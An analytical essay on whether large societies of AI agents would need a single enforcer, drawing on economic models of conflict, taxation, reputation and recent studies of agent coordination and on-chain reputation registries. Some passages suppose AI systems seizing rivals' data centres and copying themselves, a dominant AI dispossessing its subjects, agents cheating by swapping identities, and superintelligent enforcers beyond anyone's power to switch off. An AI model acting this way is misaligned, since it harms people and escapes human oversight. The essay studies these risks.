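Anarchy leaves each party much worse off as the number of parties grows. If n parties all contest one pool, each ends up with 100/(1 + m(n − 1)). With m = 1, that is 10 each for ten parties and 1 each for a hundred, because a party that produces an extra unit keeps so little of it. An enforcer who stopped the fighting and took 20 from each party would leave each with 80. The enforcer could take up to 50 from each of two parties, or up to 99 from each of a hundred, before they would be better off fighting. This fits the economist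 Douglass North's remark, quoted by Leeson, that people with a choice between anarchy and a state have chosen the state, however exploitative.

Papazyan (2025), in *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, also finds that whether power stays equal depends partly on population size. In the model, families build up power like capital and use it to win conflicts over resources. In a small society, closely matched rivals can keep pace with one another, so equality may last. Above a certain population, equality always breaks down and a few families end up with most of the power. This does not guarantee a single enforcer, because several oligarchs may share that power.

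### Would AI make force more decisive?

There are serious arguments that AI could give one country lasting dominance over its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that a small lead in AI might compound into a large one, and reports claims that a country which alone had powerful AI could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way against all rivals indefinitely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists several proposed routes to this, including missile defences that work against nuclear weapons, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, and large swarms of autonomous drones.

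Missile defence currently favours the attacker. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* estimates that each $1 spent on attack forces the defender to spend $10. If a lead in AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, that ratio would reverse. The side with the lead could then threaten others without much fear of retaliation. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. A decade later, the world would have a century's worth of progress in finding submarines, which deter attack only because they are hard to find. They offer this as an illustration and regard a decisive advantage as an open technical question.

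Conquest may also be more rewarding for AI agents than for humans. Human conquerors have to occupy territory and get some cooperation from the people who live there. An AI that seized a rival's data centre could perhaps run copies of itself there almost immediately and use them in the next attack.

Other developments could lower m. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that cheap drones with fairly simple AI can destroy tanks, air defences or even aircraft carriers that cost far more, so a rich state's expensive weapons protect it less. An AI agent could also keep copies of itself in many places, so a single defeat would be less likely to destroy it. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* cautions that even if a weapon gave states a great military advantage, they would still be limited in how far they could turn force into the political results they want.

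Cheap weapons do not necessarily favour the weak, however. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won* describes an analysis by RAND, a policy research organisation, in which a swarm of 950 simple drones beats a smaller number of better ones. In the best-known model of this type, Frederick Lanchester's square law, a side's strength is the effectiveness of each weapon multiplied by the square of the number of weapons. A side with twice as many drones can therefore match an enemy whose drones are four times as effective. This could help poor states at first, but it could also help whoever owned the most factories.

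People often ask a slightly different question, whether AI favours attack or defence. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence is very strong, because a few weapons are then enough to keep the peace. They arm most when attack and defence are evenly balanced, because extra weapons then improve their chances the most. When attack is very strong, war is likely but tends to be short, and the winner has no rival left to arm against. One of the paper's examples is the Qin conquest of China, which took nine years and ended more than two centuries of war between rival states.

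The model suggests that AI could produce a single enforcer by making attack much easier, or reduce the need for one by making defence much easier. This is not a reason for conquest, because leaders have often overestimated the power of attack, as Austria-Hungary did when it invaded Serbia in 1914, and a voluntary federation would bring the same benefits without a war.

In cyber conflict, the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts that AI will help attackers at first and defenders in the long run. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) adds that well-resourced defenders may gain while weaker states and organisations fall further behind. Defence would then protect strong parties from one another, but not weak parties from strong ones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals may judge the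 balance of power differently. On Fearon's account, such disagreement makes war more likely whatever the true value of m.

### Competing protectors

A single enforcer might also emerge from a market. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that this could happen without anybody intending it. People without a state would hire agencies to protect them and settle their disputes. Eventually, clients of two agencies would quarrel, and the agencies would disagree about who was right. If they fought and one of them usually won, the loser's clients would switch to the winner. If each won close to its own base, they would end up with separate territories. If they were evenly matched, they would accept a common court rather than keep fighting. In all three cases, nearly everyone in an area would come under one system.

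Some people would still prefer to enforce their own rights. Nozick thought the dominant agency could forbid them to use unreliable methods against its clients if it compensated them, for instance by protecting them too. The agency would then be a minimal state, much like the one Wentworth described for the case where a monopoly on violence is necessary.

Market anarchists, who think that private firms could supply law and protection, reject the prediction that one agency must come to dominate. They argue that fighting is expensive and agencies have to deal with one another repeatedly, so agencies would do better to compete on price and agree in advance on how to settle disputes. An agency known for attacking its rivals might also lose clients. Christmas replies that this could fail because protection may attract people who are good at violence and willing to take risks with it, or because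 the agencies may trust one another too little to reach a first agreement. Owners of AI agencies could perhaps choose less violent staff, but Fearon's well-informed, rational states also have difficulty reaching a first agreement.

Protectors could also keep competing without becoming peaceful. *What Kind of Order Out of Anarchy?* models protection as a business run by kings, lords or mafia dons. Typically several of them survive, and their rivalry uses up all the savings from collective protection. The population can end up worse off than it would be with no state. This undermines Nozick's prediction, but it also makes a market in protection look much less attractive than market anarchists hope.

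A further objection is that an honest person who refuses to join the agency has done nothing to deserve coercion. Christmas answers that such a person can still be a threat, because nobody knows how they will respond to an accusation or which procedures they will follow. That uncertainty might justify coercing a human who refuses to join, but it would be a weaker justification for coercing an AI agent that could show others in advance exactly what it would do.

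The evenly matched agencies fit Nozick's conclusion least well. If they accept a common court but keep their own guards, they share one set of rules but still have two armed forces, so they look more like two states with a treaty than like one state.

### States without a ruler

About 200 states trade with one another on an enormous scale and keep many of their agreements without an enforcer above them. Anderson and Gifford observe in *Order Out of Anarchy* that almost every society seems to have had some rules even for armed conflict, and that these restrain states, though imperfectly.

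Skaperdas argues that rivals have two reasons to settle besides avoiding the waste of war. Most leaders dislike gambling everything on a war, and the winner may end up with a poor mix of resources, such as plenty of land but too few people to work it.

States that settle still arm, however. Suppose two states are dividing 100, and war would destroy 20 of it. With m = 1, if they fight, each spends 20 on arms and expects to end up with 20. If they settle and divide the 100 in proportion to their arms, each spends 25 to improve its bargaining position and ends up with 25. If they agree to share 20 equally and divide only the other 80 in proportion to their arms, each spends 20 and ends up with 30. So a norm about how to divide things can reduce what both sides spend on arms without an enforcer, although both remain armed.

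Spending on arms can become a reason for war. In another of Skaperdas's examples, two states at peace split 100 equally in each of two periods and spend 20 each on arms, which leaves each with 30 per period. War in the first period would destroy 20 and eliminate the loser. The winner would then have the whole 100 in the second period and no need for arms, so each state's expected payoff from war is 20 in the first period and 50 in the second. If the states give the second period more than half as much weight as the first, both prefer to fight. Skaperdas thinks this may explain many wars of conquest.

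States spend far less on arms than the parties in Hirshleifer's model, who spend half of all resources on them when m = 1. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put world military spending in 2024 at about $2.7 trillion, or roughly 2.5% of world output. This is surely partly because a state cannot seize everything its neighbours produce. But this figure leaves out the destruction caused by major wars. The two world wars killed more than 70 million people, and a nuclear war could be worse.

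States are also an imperfect guide to what AI agents could do. There are only about 200 of them, so each can keep track of the others, which would be harder with millions of agents. Most states have a working monopoly on violence at home, and their traders depend on state courts. Strong states also regularly threaten weak ones, so dominance exists without a world government, at least in tailcalled's sense. The system of states therefore shows that the largest powers can trade and keep many agreements without a common ruler, but not that less powerful actors could do without one.

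Unrestrained force is wasteful in all these models, and a single enforcer is one remedy, though not always the only one. In Hirshleifer's model, an enforcer who takes 20 from each of two parties leaves them with 80 each. They would keep the same amount without an enforcer if better defences lowered m, the decisiveness of force, to 0.25. With a hundred parties contesting the same pool, m would have to fall to about 0.0025, at which point a party with twice its rival's force would gain almost nothing from it. Hobbes's case for a single enforcer is therefore much stronger for a large number of agents that can all reach the same computers and bank accounts than for agents that can each secure what they own.

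## Does a single enforcer bring a whole hierarchy with it?

Even if a large society of AI agents needed a monopoly on violence, it might need only Wentworth's minimal state, which has a single layer of dominance. This outcome is more likely if a ruler greedy only for resources would choose such a state and tax moderately, as Wentworth suspected.

### What a ruler greedy for resources would do

The economist Mancur Olson analysed this kind of ruler in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). He took his central idea from 1920s China, where warlords controlled much of the country, taxed people heavily and kept much of the money. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, also used his army to suppress bandits. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits, even though he took from them year after year. Olson argued that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind,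 so his victims have little reason to produce. A "stationary bandit" who keeps other thieves out collects more by taking only part of what people make, because they then keep producing.

Suppose that a ruler's subjects produce 100 when they pay no tax, and that their output falls steadily as the tax rate rises:

output = 100 × (1 − tax rate).

| Tax rate | Output | Ruler collects | Subjects keep |
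|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 20% | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A ruler who takes everything destroys output and ends up with nothing. The ruler collects the most at a tax rate of 50%, because above that he loses more from lower output than he gains from the higher rate. The exact figure depends on how strongly people respond to taxes.

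This supports half of Wentworth's guess. A greedy ruler has good reason to protect production and keep other robbers away, but it would not tax lightly. At a 50% tax rate, half of the possible output is never produced, so subjects keep a quarter of what they would have without taxes. Olson thinks the Bourbon kings of France and the Habsburg kings of Spain collected all they could, and that the Roman Empire eventually raised taxes at least to the point where revenue peaks. Such a ruler would also spend too little on courts and roads. It receives only half of any extra output, so it stops spending when another $1 would raise output by less than $2.

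A ruler that also earns income in the market has reason to tax more lightly. In the example, a ruling group that earned a third of all market income would do best with a tax of 25%, and one that earned half or more would not tax others for its own benefit at all, because it would lose too much of its own income. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1996) proves a general result of this kind for democratic majorities. Real democracies may still have high taxes, as tailcalled pointed out, partly because small interest groups bear so little of the cost of what they demand. The result suggests that an AI enforcer's share in the economy could matter as much as its temperament.

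A very well-informed ruler could collect more by charging a fixed amount instead of taxing each extra unit of output. If the charge totaled 35, its subjects would keep everything above that and so would still have reason to produce 100. The ruler would get 35 instead of 25, and they would keep 65 instead of 25, though they would work harder for it. Human rulers seldom know enough to set such charges without ruining some people, but an AI enforcer might. Such a charge is close to the property taxes Wentworth had in mind. It would leave people free to run their own affairs, although the ruler could raise it until working was barely worthwhile.

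These calculations assume that the ruler expects to stay in power. Suppose a workshop is worth 100 and brings in 10 a year in tax. A ruler who expects to last twenty years will leave it alone, but one who expects to last five will seize it. Olson thinks people used to favor royal dynasties partly because a king who cares about his heirs has reason to look further ahead. An AI would not die of old age, but it might expect a rival to defeat it or its developer to replace it with a newer model. Even a patient ruler has trouble winning trust, and people invest less when they know that an absolute ruler can overrule any judge who tries to hold it to a promise.

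*Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that stationary bandits such as Stalin and Mao may have been maximising personal power, not revenue. Wentworth could accept that, because he thinks human rulers crave dominance. But the post also suggests that a stationary bandit may be keener to control the population because he has so much to lose, and this could apply to a ruler that cares only about resources. Suppose that free subjects yield 25 a year but have a 20% chance of overthrowing the ruler each year. The ruler can expect to last five years and collect 125. If close control cuts revenue to 15 a year and the risk to 5%, the ruler can expect to last twenty years and collect 300, so it would choose control even if it wanted only revenue. South Korea's dictators faced a version of this problem, because the economy they built up eventually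 helped to remove them from power.

### Full and partial protection

In tailcalled's forecast, the hierarchy ends only if the dominant AI fully protects the weaker agents from one another. If it guards its own data centres and destroys any weapon that could threaten it, but ignores what the other agents do among themselves, the strongest of them can force the rest to pay it. If that agent also cares only about its own position, the next strongest can do the same to those below, and so on until the agents at the bottom have nothing worth taking. Medieval kings similarly often left barons to tax and judge their own peasants.

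A ruler that lives on taxes has reason to prevent this. Suppose that it takes 50%, and that a local strongman then takes half of what its subjects have left. The subjects now keep a quarter of what they produce, so their output falls from 50 to 25. The ruler's revenue falls from 25 to 12.5, while the strongman and the subjects get 6.25 each. It would be worth paying up to 12.5 to get rid of the strongman. A ruler greedy for resources therefore has reason to maintain a single layer of dominance, as Wentworth expected, provided that policing costs less than the revenue it recovers.

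Human rulers also tolerate ranks beneath them because they need generals, police and tax collectors, and often secure their loyalty by letting them exploit others. An AI enforcer could perhaps do this work with copies of itself, which would need no such reward as long as they shared its aims. A single layer may therefore be easier for an AI to maintain than for human rulers.

Even full protection of property would not remove every threat. If one agent owned the only power station, it could threaten to disconnect any agent that displeased it, and the enforcer would protect its right to do so. The other agents would have to give way, whether we call this dominance, as Tailcalled would, or bargaining power, as Wentworth probably would. Tailcalled expects fully protected agents to withdraw into their own affairs, but they can do that only if each has its own supply of energy and computing power,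 or at least a choice of suppliers.

### When the ruler no longer needs its subjects

Tailcalled also argued that a dominant AI would have no use for a market, since it could handle everything itself. Wentworth had considered a similar case while discussing companies in the comments on *Three Notions of “Power”*. If one AI could keep track of everything, he wrote, he would expect no hierarchy, because there would be no need for several agents. Tailcalled replied that this was mostly what the forecast of a single dominant AI meant. They agree that one sufficiently capable AI might work alone, but Wentworth's argument for markets concerns the case where no single mind can do everything.

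An AI could lose its reason to protect others well before it reached that point. At the 50% tax rate, it collects 25 from subjects who produce 50. If it could use their land, energy and machines to produce 30 itself, it would gain by seizing them, even though total output would fall from 50 to 30. It would need to be only slightly more than half as productive as its subjects are under the tax. With the fixed charge, it would have to produce more than 35 from resources its subjects use to produce 100. So a ruler that collects revenue more efficiently has a stronger motive to keep its subjects producing.

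The usual economic case for trade between unequal parties gives the weaker side little protection from a ruler with a monopoly on violence. A very capable agent can gain by trading with a less capable one because its own time is scarce, but that case for trade depends on each side keeping its resources, and such a ruler can take them. Olson compares this ruler, his "stationary bandit", to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. A rancher who can earn more by growing wheat on the same land will soon get rid of the cattle, and a ruler who can put its subjects' resources to more profitable use has a similar incentive to stop supporting them.

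The research organisation Forethought warns in *How to Make the Future Better* that even democratic countries could become autocratic once they no longer need human labour for their economies or armed forces. This could happen without an AI seizing power for itself. Governments that want resources would lose one practical reason to keep citizens prosperous and willing to cooperate, though law or the rulers' own values might still protect citizens' rights.

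### Do restrained rulers lose?

A ruler that leaves its subjects alone might also lose power to one that does not. Tailcalled expected this, and added that people who mainly wanted resources would do better to serve rulers who sought dominance than to compete with them. Wentworth's argument relied on market economies producing more than autocracies and therefore being better armed.

Most of the relevant research compares democracies with autocracies, which is not quite the comparison Wentworth needs. An autocrat can allow markets, as China's government has done on a huge scale, and Wentworth's minimal state could itself be an autocracy. Still, the research bears on whether states that restrain their rulers become richer and win more wars.

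The evidence on growth gives him some support. Marginal Revolution's *Is Democracy Doomed?* (2019) observes that democracies are much richer than other countries, but that most attempts to show that democracy causes growth have found weak effects at best. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) found a larger effect in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*. After accounting for lasting differences between countries and existing GDP trends, they estimated that becoming a democracy raises GDP per person by about 20% in the long run.

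That is a substantial benefit for the people who live there, but a small military advantage. Suppose two countries have equal populations, and one is 20% richer per person because it is a democracy. If the democracy spends 5% of its GDP on its armed forces, the autocracy can match it by spending 6%. Some countries differ in wealth by much more than 20%, but the estimate suggests that most of that difference has other causes.

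Olson cites a finding by the political scientist David Lake that democracies have been about twice as likely to win wars as dictatorships, but wealth may explain much of this. In *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness*, the political scientist Michael Beckley compared the effects of democracy and economic development in hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987. More developed states consistently outfought less developed ones. Once he took development into account, democracy made states fight slightly worse, if it had any effect. According to the Wilson Quarterly (2010), income per person was the best single predictor of the winner in 381 battles, and the American defeat in Vietnam was the most obvious exception.

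The evidence therefore supports Wentworth's link between industry and military strength, but it shows no further advantage in battle for a restrained government. Recent wars don't settle the matter either. Noahpinion's *Western democracies are actually pretty good at war* lists several failures, including the American withdrawal from Afghanistan and democratic Armenia's defeat by autocratic Azerbaijan in 2020, but also Ukraine's success in fighting a much larger and richer Russia to a standstill.

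Rulers can also obtain modern weapons without building a modern economy. Scientia's *Democratisation Becomes Less Likely When Arms Technology Surpasses Economic Development* describes research on this by Jacob Hariri and Asger Wingender. In 2010, the poorest countries had a lower GDP per person than the richest had in 1820, yet on average they had adopted as many military technologies as the rich countries had in the 1960s. Hariri and Wingender argue that such weapons help autocrats resist demands for democracy. Imported weapons can be enough to hold down a poor population even though they may not defeat a rich enemy.

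The historical link between free markets and military power might also weaken in an AI economy. Markets have an advantage partly because people work harder and invest more when they can keep the proceeds. Two rulers with the same AI systems and similar factories might produce equally well without offering that reward, and the one that put more of its output into weapons would then be stronger. The advantage Wentworth describes would survive if production still depended on many independent agents whose knowledge no ruler could gather.

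A ruler with no serious rivals would not face this pressure and could leave its subjects alone. But the lack of rivals would also remove one of the main restraints on past governments. Olson attributes limited government in England after 1689 to a stalemate among groups, none of which could overpower the others. They accepted a parliament that included them all, and wanted independent courts and a bill of rights to protect them from one another. A single enforcer with overwhelming force would need some other kind of restraint.

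### AI nightwatchmen

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe*, published in August 2026, proposes building that restraint into the enforcer. The idea comes from a supplement on governing space to *AI 2040*, a plan by the non-profit AI Futures Project. The plan would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The supplement suggested that every probe sent to colonise another star system might have to carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman". The name comes from Nozick's term for the minimal state.

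The proposal concerns space because ordinary policing can't work across such distances. If an aggressor conquered a galaxy, others might not learn of it for millions of years, and might then prefer to strengthen their own defences. Contracts would have the same problem. Forethought imagines someone on Earth and someone in the Andromeda galaxy each promising to use resources in a way the other values. The person on Earth could keep the bargain for two million years before learning that the other had cheated. Enforcement therefore has to be local and has to prevent the worst violations instead of punishing them.

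Each nightwatchman would have a decisive strategic advantage in its colony. To keep it, the nightwatchman would monitor industrial growth and make sure that any new superintelligence either shared its aims or could not interfere with it. It would let no probe leave without a copy of itself on board. It would enforce only a few rules. Colonies would have to respect one another's property, and nobody could create suffering on an astronomical scale or do anything that might destroy the universe. (Some theories in physics allow for vacuum decay, which would destroy everything in a region expanding at the speed of light.) Colonists could also ask the nightwatchman to enforce contracts with other star systems, and it might collect taxes for shared projects. Otherwise, colonies would govern themselves.

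Within a colony, this would be only partial protection in tailcalled's sense. Nightwatchmen would stop one colony from seizing another's resources, but colonists could apparently live under a dictator as long as he broke none of the few universal rules. Each colony could then develop its own hierarchy. More universal rules could prevent that, but nightwatchmen would have more to supervise and colonists would have less freedom to choose how they live.

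Forethought does not settle who would write the code. It wants people to decide on the rules only after careful reflection, even if that delays the first probes, and expects legitimate authorities to send updates later. For example, if everyone voted for a new prohibition, every nightwatchman would adopt it, but Forethought leaves open who would vote and how. Whoever controlled the updates would hold much of the power, since a false or corrupt update could turn every nightwatchman against the people it was supposed to protect. Making the code hard to change would reduce that danger but could preserve its mistakes for a very long time. Very distant colonies would eventually stop receiving updates because the universe is expanding.

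Forethought relies mainly on design to keep nightwatchmen within the code. It hopes that engineers will eventually be able to build AI systems with a precisely limited task and prove that they are secure. The methods would include backups, error correction and formally verified software, which is mathematically proven to meet its specification. This would be a new answer to Olson's problem of the ruler whose promises nobody can enforce, because the nightwatchman would be unable to break its promises and people could check this before giving it power.

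Such a proof would help only if the specification were right, because it could show that a program follows a given definition of property or suffering, but not that the definition matches what people meant. Nightwatchmen would also have to be extremely reliable. In a footnote, Forethought asks that the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, be far below one. It describes billions of galaxies, each with millions of star systems, which makes at least a million billion systems. If each nightwatchman had one chance in a million billion of failing, the expected number of failures would still be about one. Identical nightwatchmen could also share a fault and all fail together. Different designs would avoid that, but each new design would be another chance to make a mistake.

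Forethought admits that the surveillance would have to be fairly extensive, perhaps covering every large industrial plant, and that nobody should trust today's governments with such power. It would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code. A reader of *A nightwatchman on every probe* on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested a more gradual approach: increasing everyone's resources about tenfold at a time and studying what went wrong before leaving the solar system. Such trials could expose many faults in the code, but they would be a poorer test of how a nightwatchman behaves once nobody can switch it off.

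## Can norms and reputation keep order among very many AI agents?

Wentworth thought that norms and reputation could keep order even in a large society of AI agents, which need not share humans' mental limits. If he is right, agents with better memories could keep order this way in a market of millions, as villagers do among a few hundred people.

### When honesty pays

Researchers usually study this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A player gets 1 more by cheating than by cooperating, whatever the other player does, so two selfish players who meet only once will both cheat and get 1 each instead of 2.

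Repeated dealing can change their minds. Suppose that after every round there is a chance, d, that the same two players will meet again, and that each cooperates until the other cheats and then cheats for good. A player who cheats gains 1 now but gets 1 instead of 2 in every later round. On average there will be d/(1 − d) later rounds, so honesty pays if

d/(1 − d) ≥ 1, which means d ≥ 1/2.

In a large market, an agent may never meet the same partner twice. A cheat then has nothing to fear from the victim, but other agents may hear about it. Let q be the chance that an act of cheating becomes known to everyone, after which every later partner cheats the offender in return. The expected loss is now q × d/(1 − d), so honesty pays if

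q ≥ (1 − d)/d.

If d is 0.9, an 11% chance of exposure is enough. If d is 0.6, the chance has to be 67%, and if d is below 0.5, even certain exposure will not deter a cheat. The number of agents does not appear in this formula, so a large population makes honesty harder to sustain only if it slows the spread of news or shortens the time agents expect to stay in business.

News rarely reaches everybody, though. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) cites a rule from the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund for the more realistic case in which each new partner has a separate chance, q, of knowing an agent's record. A habitual cheat gets 3 from partners who don't know its record and 1 from those who do, or 3 − 2q on average, while an honest agent gets 2. An honest agent therefore does better if q is more than one half. In general, q has to exceed the cost of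 cooperating divided by the benefit to the partner, which here is 1 divided by 2.

Meeting these conditions makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. An agent that expects everyone else to cheat does best to cheat too, so universal cheating is also stable. Mistakes also make forgiveness hard to calibrate. If agents never forgive, a single late delivery or false accusation can end an honest partnership, but if they forgive too easily, cheating carries little penalty.

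### Traders, judges and ranchers

Reputation has sometimes kept people honest over long distances. The economist Avner Greif studied the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who did business around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They sent goods to agents in distant ports, who could easily have lied about the selling price and kept the difference. Greif concluded from letters that survived in a Cairo synagogue that the traders passed on news of cheating and that all of them refused to employ an agent who had cheated any of them.

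This worked within a closed group, but members had little reason to hire outsiders, because they did not know outsiders' records and could not threaten them with exclusion. Greif contrasted the Maghribis with the Genoese, who relied more on courts and could employ strangers more easily. The historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie doubt that the Maghribis were so different. They argue that the Maghribis also used courts and that there is little evidence for collective boycotts, which Greif disputes.

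A shared record can extend reputation to strangers. In 1990, Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast published a model of the law merchant, the body of commercial custom that private judges applied at medieval fairs such as those in Champagne. Before making a deal, a trader pays the judge to find out whether the other party has an unpaid judgment. If the deal goes wrong, the victim can complain and the judge can award damages. The judge cannot force anyone to pay, but a trader who refuses will find it hard to do business at the next fair. Each trader needs to ask only one question before a deal, even though a thousand traders form 499,500 pairs.

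The judge becomes powerful because he can take a bribe to hide a bad record or threaten to invent one. In the model, he stays honest only if his future fees are worth more to him than the bribes. Edwards and Ogilvie dispute this history too. The counts of Champagne had officials who protected merchants and enforced debts. The fairs declined after the French crown took over the county and no longer offered foreign merchants the same security.

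In *Order without Law* (1991), the legal scholar Robert Ellickson described a more recent case from Shasta County, California. When cattle strayed onto a neighbour's land, ranchers seldom consulted the law, and many were wrong about what it said. They followed a norm that owners should control their animals, and kept rough mental track of favours and damage. Neighbours gossiped about people who ignored the norm, and if that failed, an angry neighbour might threaten the cattle. The norm was weaker against people who had little stake in local opinion. One large cattle owner ignored complaints until his neighbours persuaded the county to change the law, and drivers who hit cattle on the highway usually turned to insurers and lawyers.

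Ellickson's ranchers used threats. Like the foragers who keep down a would-be ruler, they practised some dominance in tailcalled's sense, but no single rancher had a monopoly on it. They also lived in a country with police and courts, which probably stopped quarrels over cattle from turning into feuds.

### Is human memory the obstacle?

Wentworth refers to Dunbar's number to explain why such arrangements fail in large groups. In 1992, the anthropologist Robin Dunbar compared primate species and found that those with a relatively large neocortex, the outer part of the brain, tend to live in larger groups. He extended this trend to humans and estimated a group size of about 148. Patrik Lindenfors, Andreas Wartel and Johan Lind repeated the calculation in 2021 with newer data and different statistical methods. Their estimates ranged from 16 to 109 and were so uncertain (from 4 to 520 people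 with one method) that they considered it futile to name any one number.

Even an exact number would explain only part of the problem, because Dunbar was estimating how many people someone can know personally, and a seller's reputation can reach buyers who have never met the seller. Strangers on eBay rely on ratings to trade, and Hu and colleagues note that sellers with strong records can charge more. But large societies kept their courts and police even after writing overcame the limits of memory, so better memory alone is unlikely to remove the need for an enforcer.

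More capable models seem able to reach agreement in larger groups. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each agent one of two meaningless options, such as the letters k and z. A program repeatedly picked one agent, showed it what all the others currently favoured, and asked it to choose again. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, two of the most capable models in the study, reached unanimous agreement in all 20 runs. Two weaker models, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo, never did.

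The researchers used a number, β, to measure how strongly an agent follows the majority. If three quarters of the others favour one option, an agent picks it 73% of the time with a β of 1 and 97% of the time with a β of 3.5. A group of N agents can reach and keep a consensus if β is at least about half the natural logarithm of N, because each agent's chance of straying from a unanimous group is then at most about 1 in N. The required β is therefore about 3.5 for a thousand agents and only 6.9 for a million. For most models, however, β fell as the group grew.

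De Marzo and colleagues estimated that consensus becomes impractical in groups of more than about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no sign of reaching its limit at 1,000, the largest group they tried. Far more capable models have appeared since, so the limits may now be much higher.

This supports Wentworth's idea that the size of a self-organizing group depends on its members' abilities, but the agents had no memory and nothing to gain by disagreeing. Their task was like choosing which side of the road to drive on. Anyone who breaks that convention is likely to suffer for it, whereas a borrower who doesn't repay a debt keeps the money.

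### Copies and new names

Human reputation relies on the fact that someone who cheats on Monday is still the same person on Friday. An AI agent consists of a model, instructions, tools and a memory, and its owner can change any of these while keeping the agent's name and rating. Hu and colleagues describe several ways to exploit this. An owner can swap a good model for a cheaper one, replace an agent that has a bad record with a new one within seconds, or copy a trusted agent and alter the copy. An agent can also make thousands of small, honest deals in a few hours and then use its record to cheat on a large one.

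Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation is unsuitable for governing such agents and that safeguards should constrain agents as they act, which goes too far. Companies replace their staff, suppliers and machinery and still have reputations, because their owners lose money if quality falls. Hu and colleagues also doubt that bad ratings can deter an agent that feels no pain and may forget its punishment. But the calculations above require only that the agent, or whoever controls it, lose something it wants by cheating. Copying may even help honest agents. If one copy cheats, its victims learn something about every agent with the same model and instructions, if they can identify those agents.

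Identities that are easy to replace are a more serious problem. If everyone trusts newcomers, an agent can cheat for a payoff of 3, change its name and cheat again for as long as it likes. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) discusses a convention that prevents this by making newcomers "pay their dues", which means accepting poor treatment from established players. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a newcomer might have to accept 0 in its first round. Compared with staying honest, an established agent that cheated and changed its name would then gain 1 now and lose 2 in the next round, so cheating would not be worthwhile if the chance of another round was at least one half.

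This arrangement hurts honest newcomers. An agent with a hundred rounds ahead of it loses only 1% of its income, but an agent created for a single deal loses all of it. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement can sustain much more cooperation than this one in a large population whose members can change their names, have limited lives and occasionally make mistakes. They also consider entry fees, which keep out some honest players, and free identities that each player can obtain only once. For AI agents, the last option requires someone to decide what counts as one agent.

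A good reputation can also make cheating more tempting. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose clients entrust more to it as its record improves. Suppose such an agent earns $20 a month and usually holds $500 of its clients' money. If it ran off with the money and needed six months without income to re-establish itself under a new name, it would gain $500 and lose $120 in earnings. A deposit of $380, forfeited if it cheats, would remove the temptation. But honest agents would have to tie up money in deposits too, and Gatta and colleagues point out that this can affect how much effort they put into their work.

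### Registries, fake reviews and responsibility

One public reputation system for AI agents, ERC-8004, went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. It is a proposed standard for registering agents on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single party controls. Anyone can register an agent, and others can then rate it. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the records on Ethereum and two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, up to 13 May 2026.

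By then the three had more than 170,000 registrations, but most were placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description and at least one working service address. The ratings were even less useful, because between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, behaved like fake accounts under common control. On Base, removing their reviews left 87% of the rated agents with none. The median cost of faking or ruining a reputation was about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two.

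The registry forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can easily open another account. Xiong and colleagues also found that few ratings came with proof that the reviewer had ever dealt with the agent. Requiring proof of payment would make fake reviews more expensive, though an owner might still pay itself. These figures come from the first few months of a new system with little real business on it, so they are poor evidence about a mature market. They do suggest that more records don't help much if anyone can invent them for a few cents.

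Hu and colleagues cite two mathematical results to explain why fake identities are so hard to stop. First, without a central authority to limit identities, an attacker can always create more. Second, no useful reputation score can resist fake identities if it treats all agents alike and depends only on who has rated whom. Each agent can avoid the second limit by starting with the partners it already trusts and giving their reports more weight.

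*AgentValve* (2026) uses trust links to limit what a buyer can lose. If honest agents have extended a total of $50 of credit to a group that a cheat controls, the group cannot take more than $50 from them, even if the cheat adds ten thousand fake members who all vouch for one another. A global score sets no such limit, because a buyer who believes a false score may risk any amount. However, an honest newcomer whom nobody vouches for gets no credit, so this protection burdens newcomers, as Friedman and Resnick's dues and the Maghribi traders' system also did.

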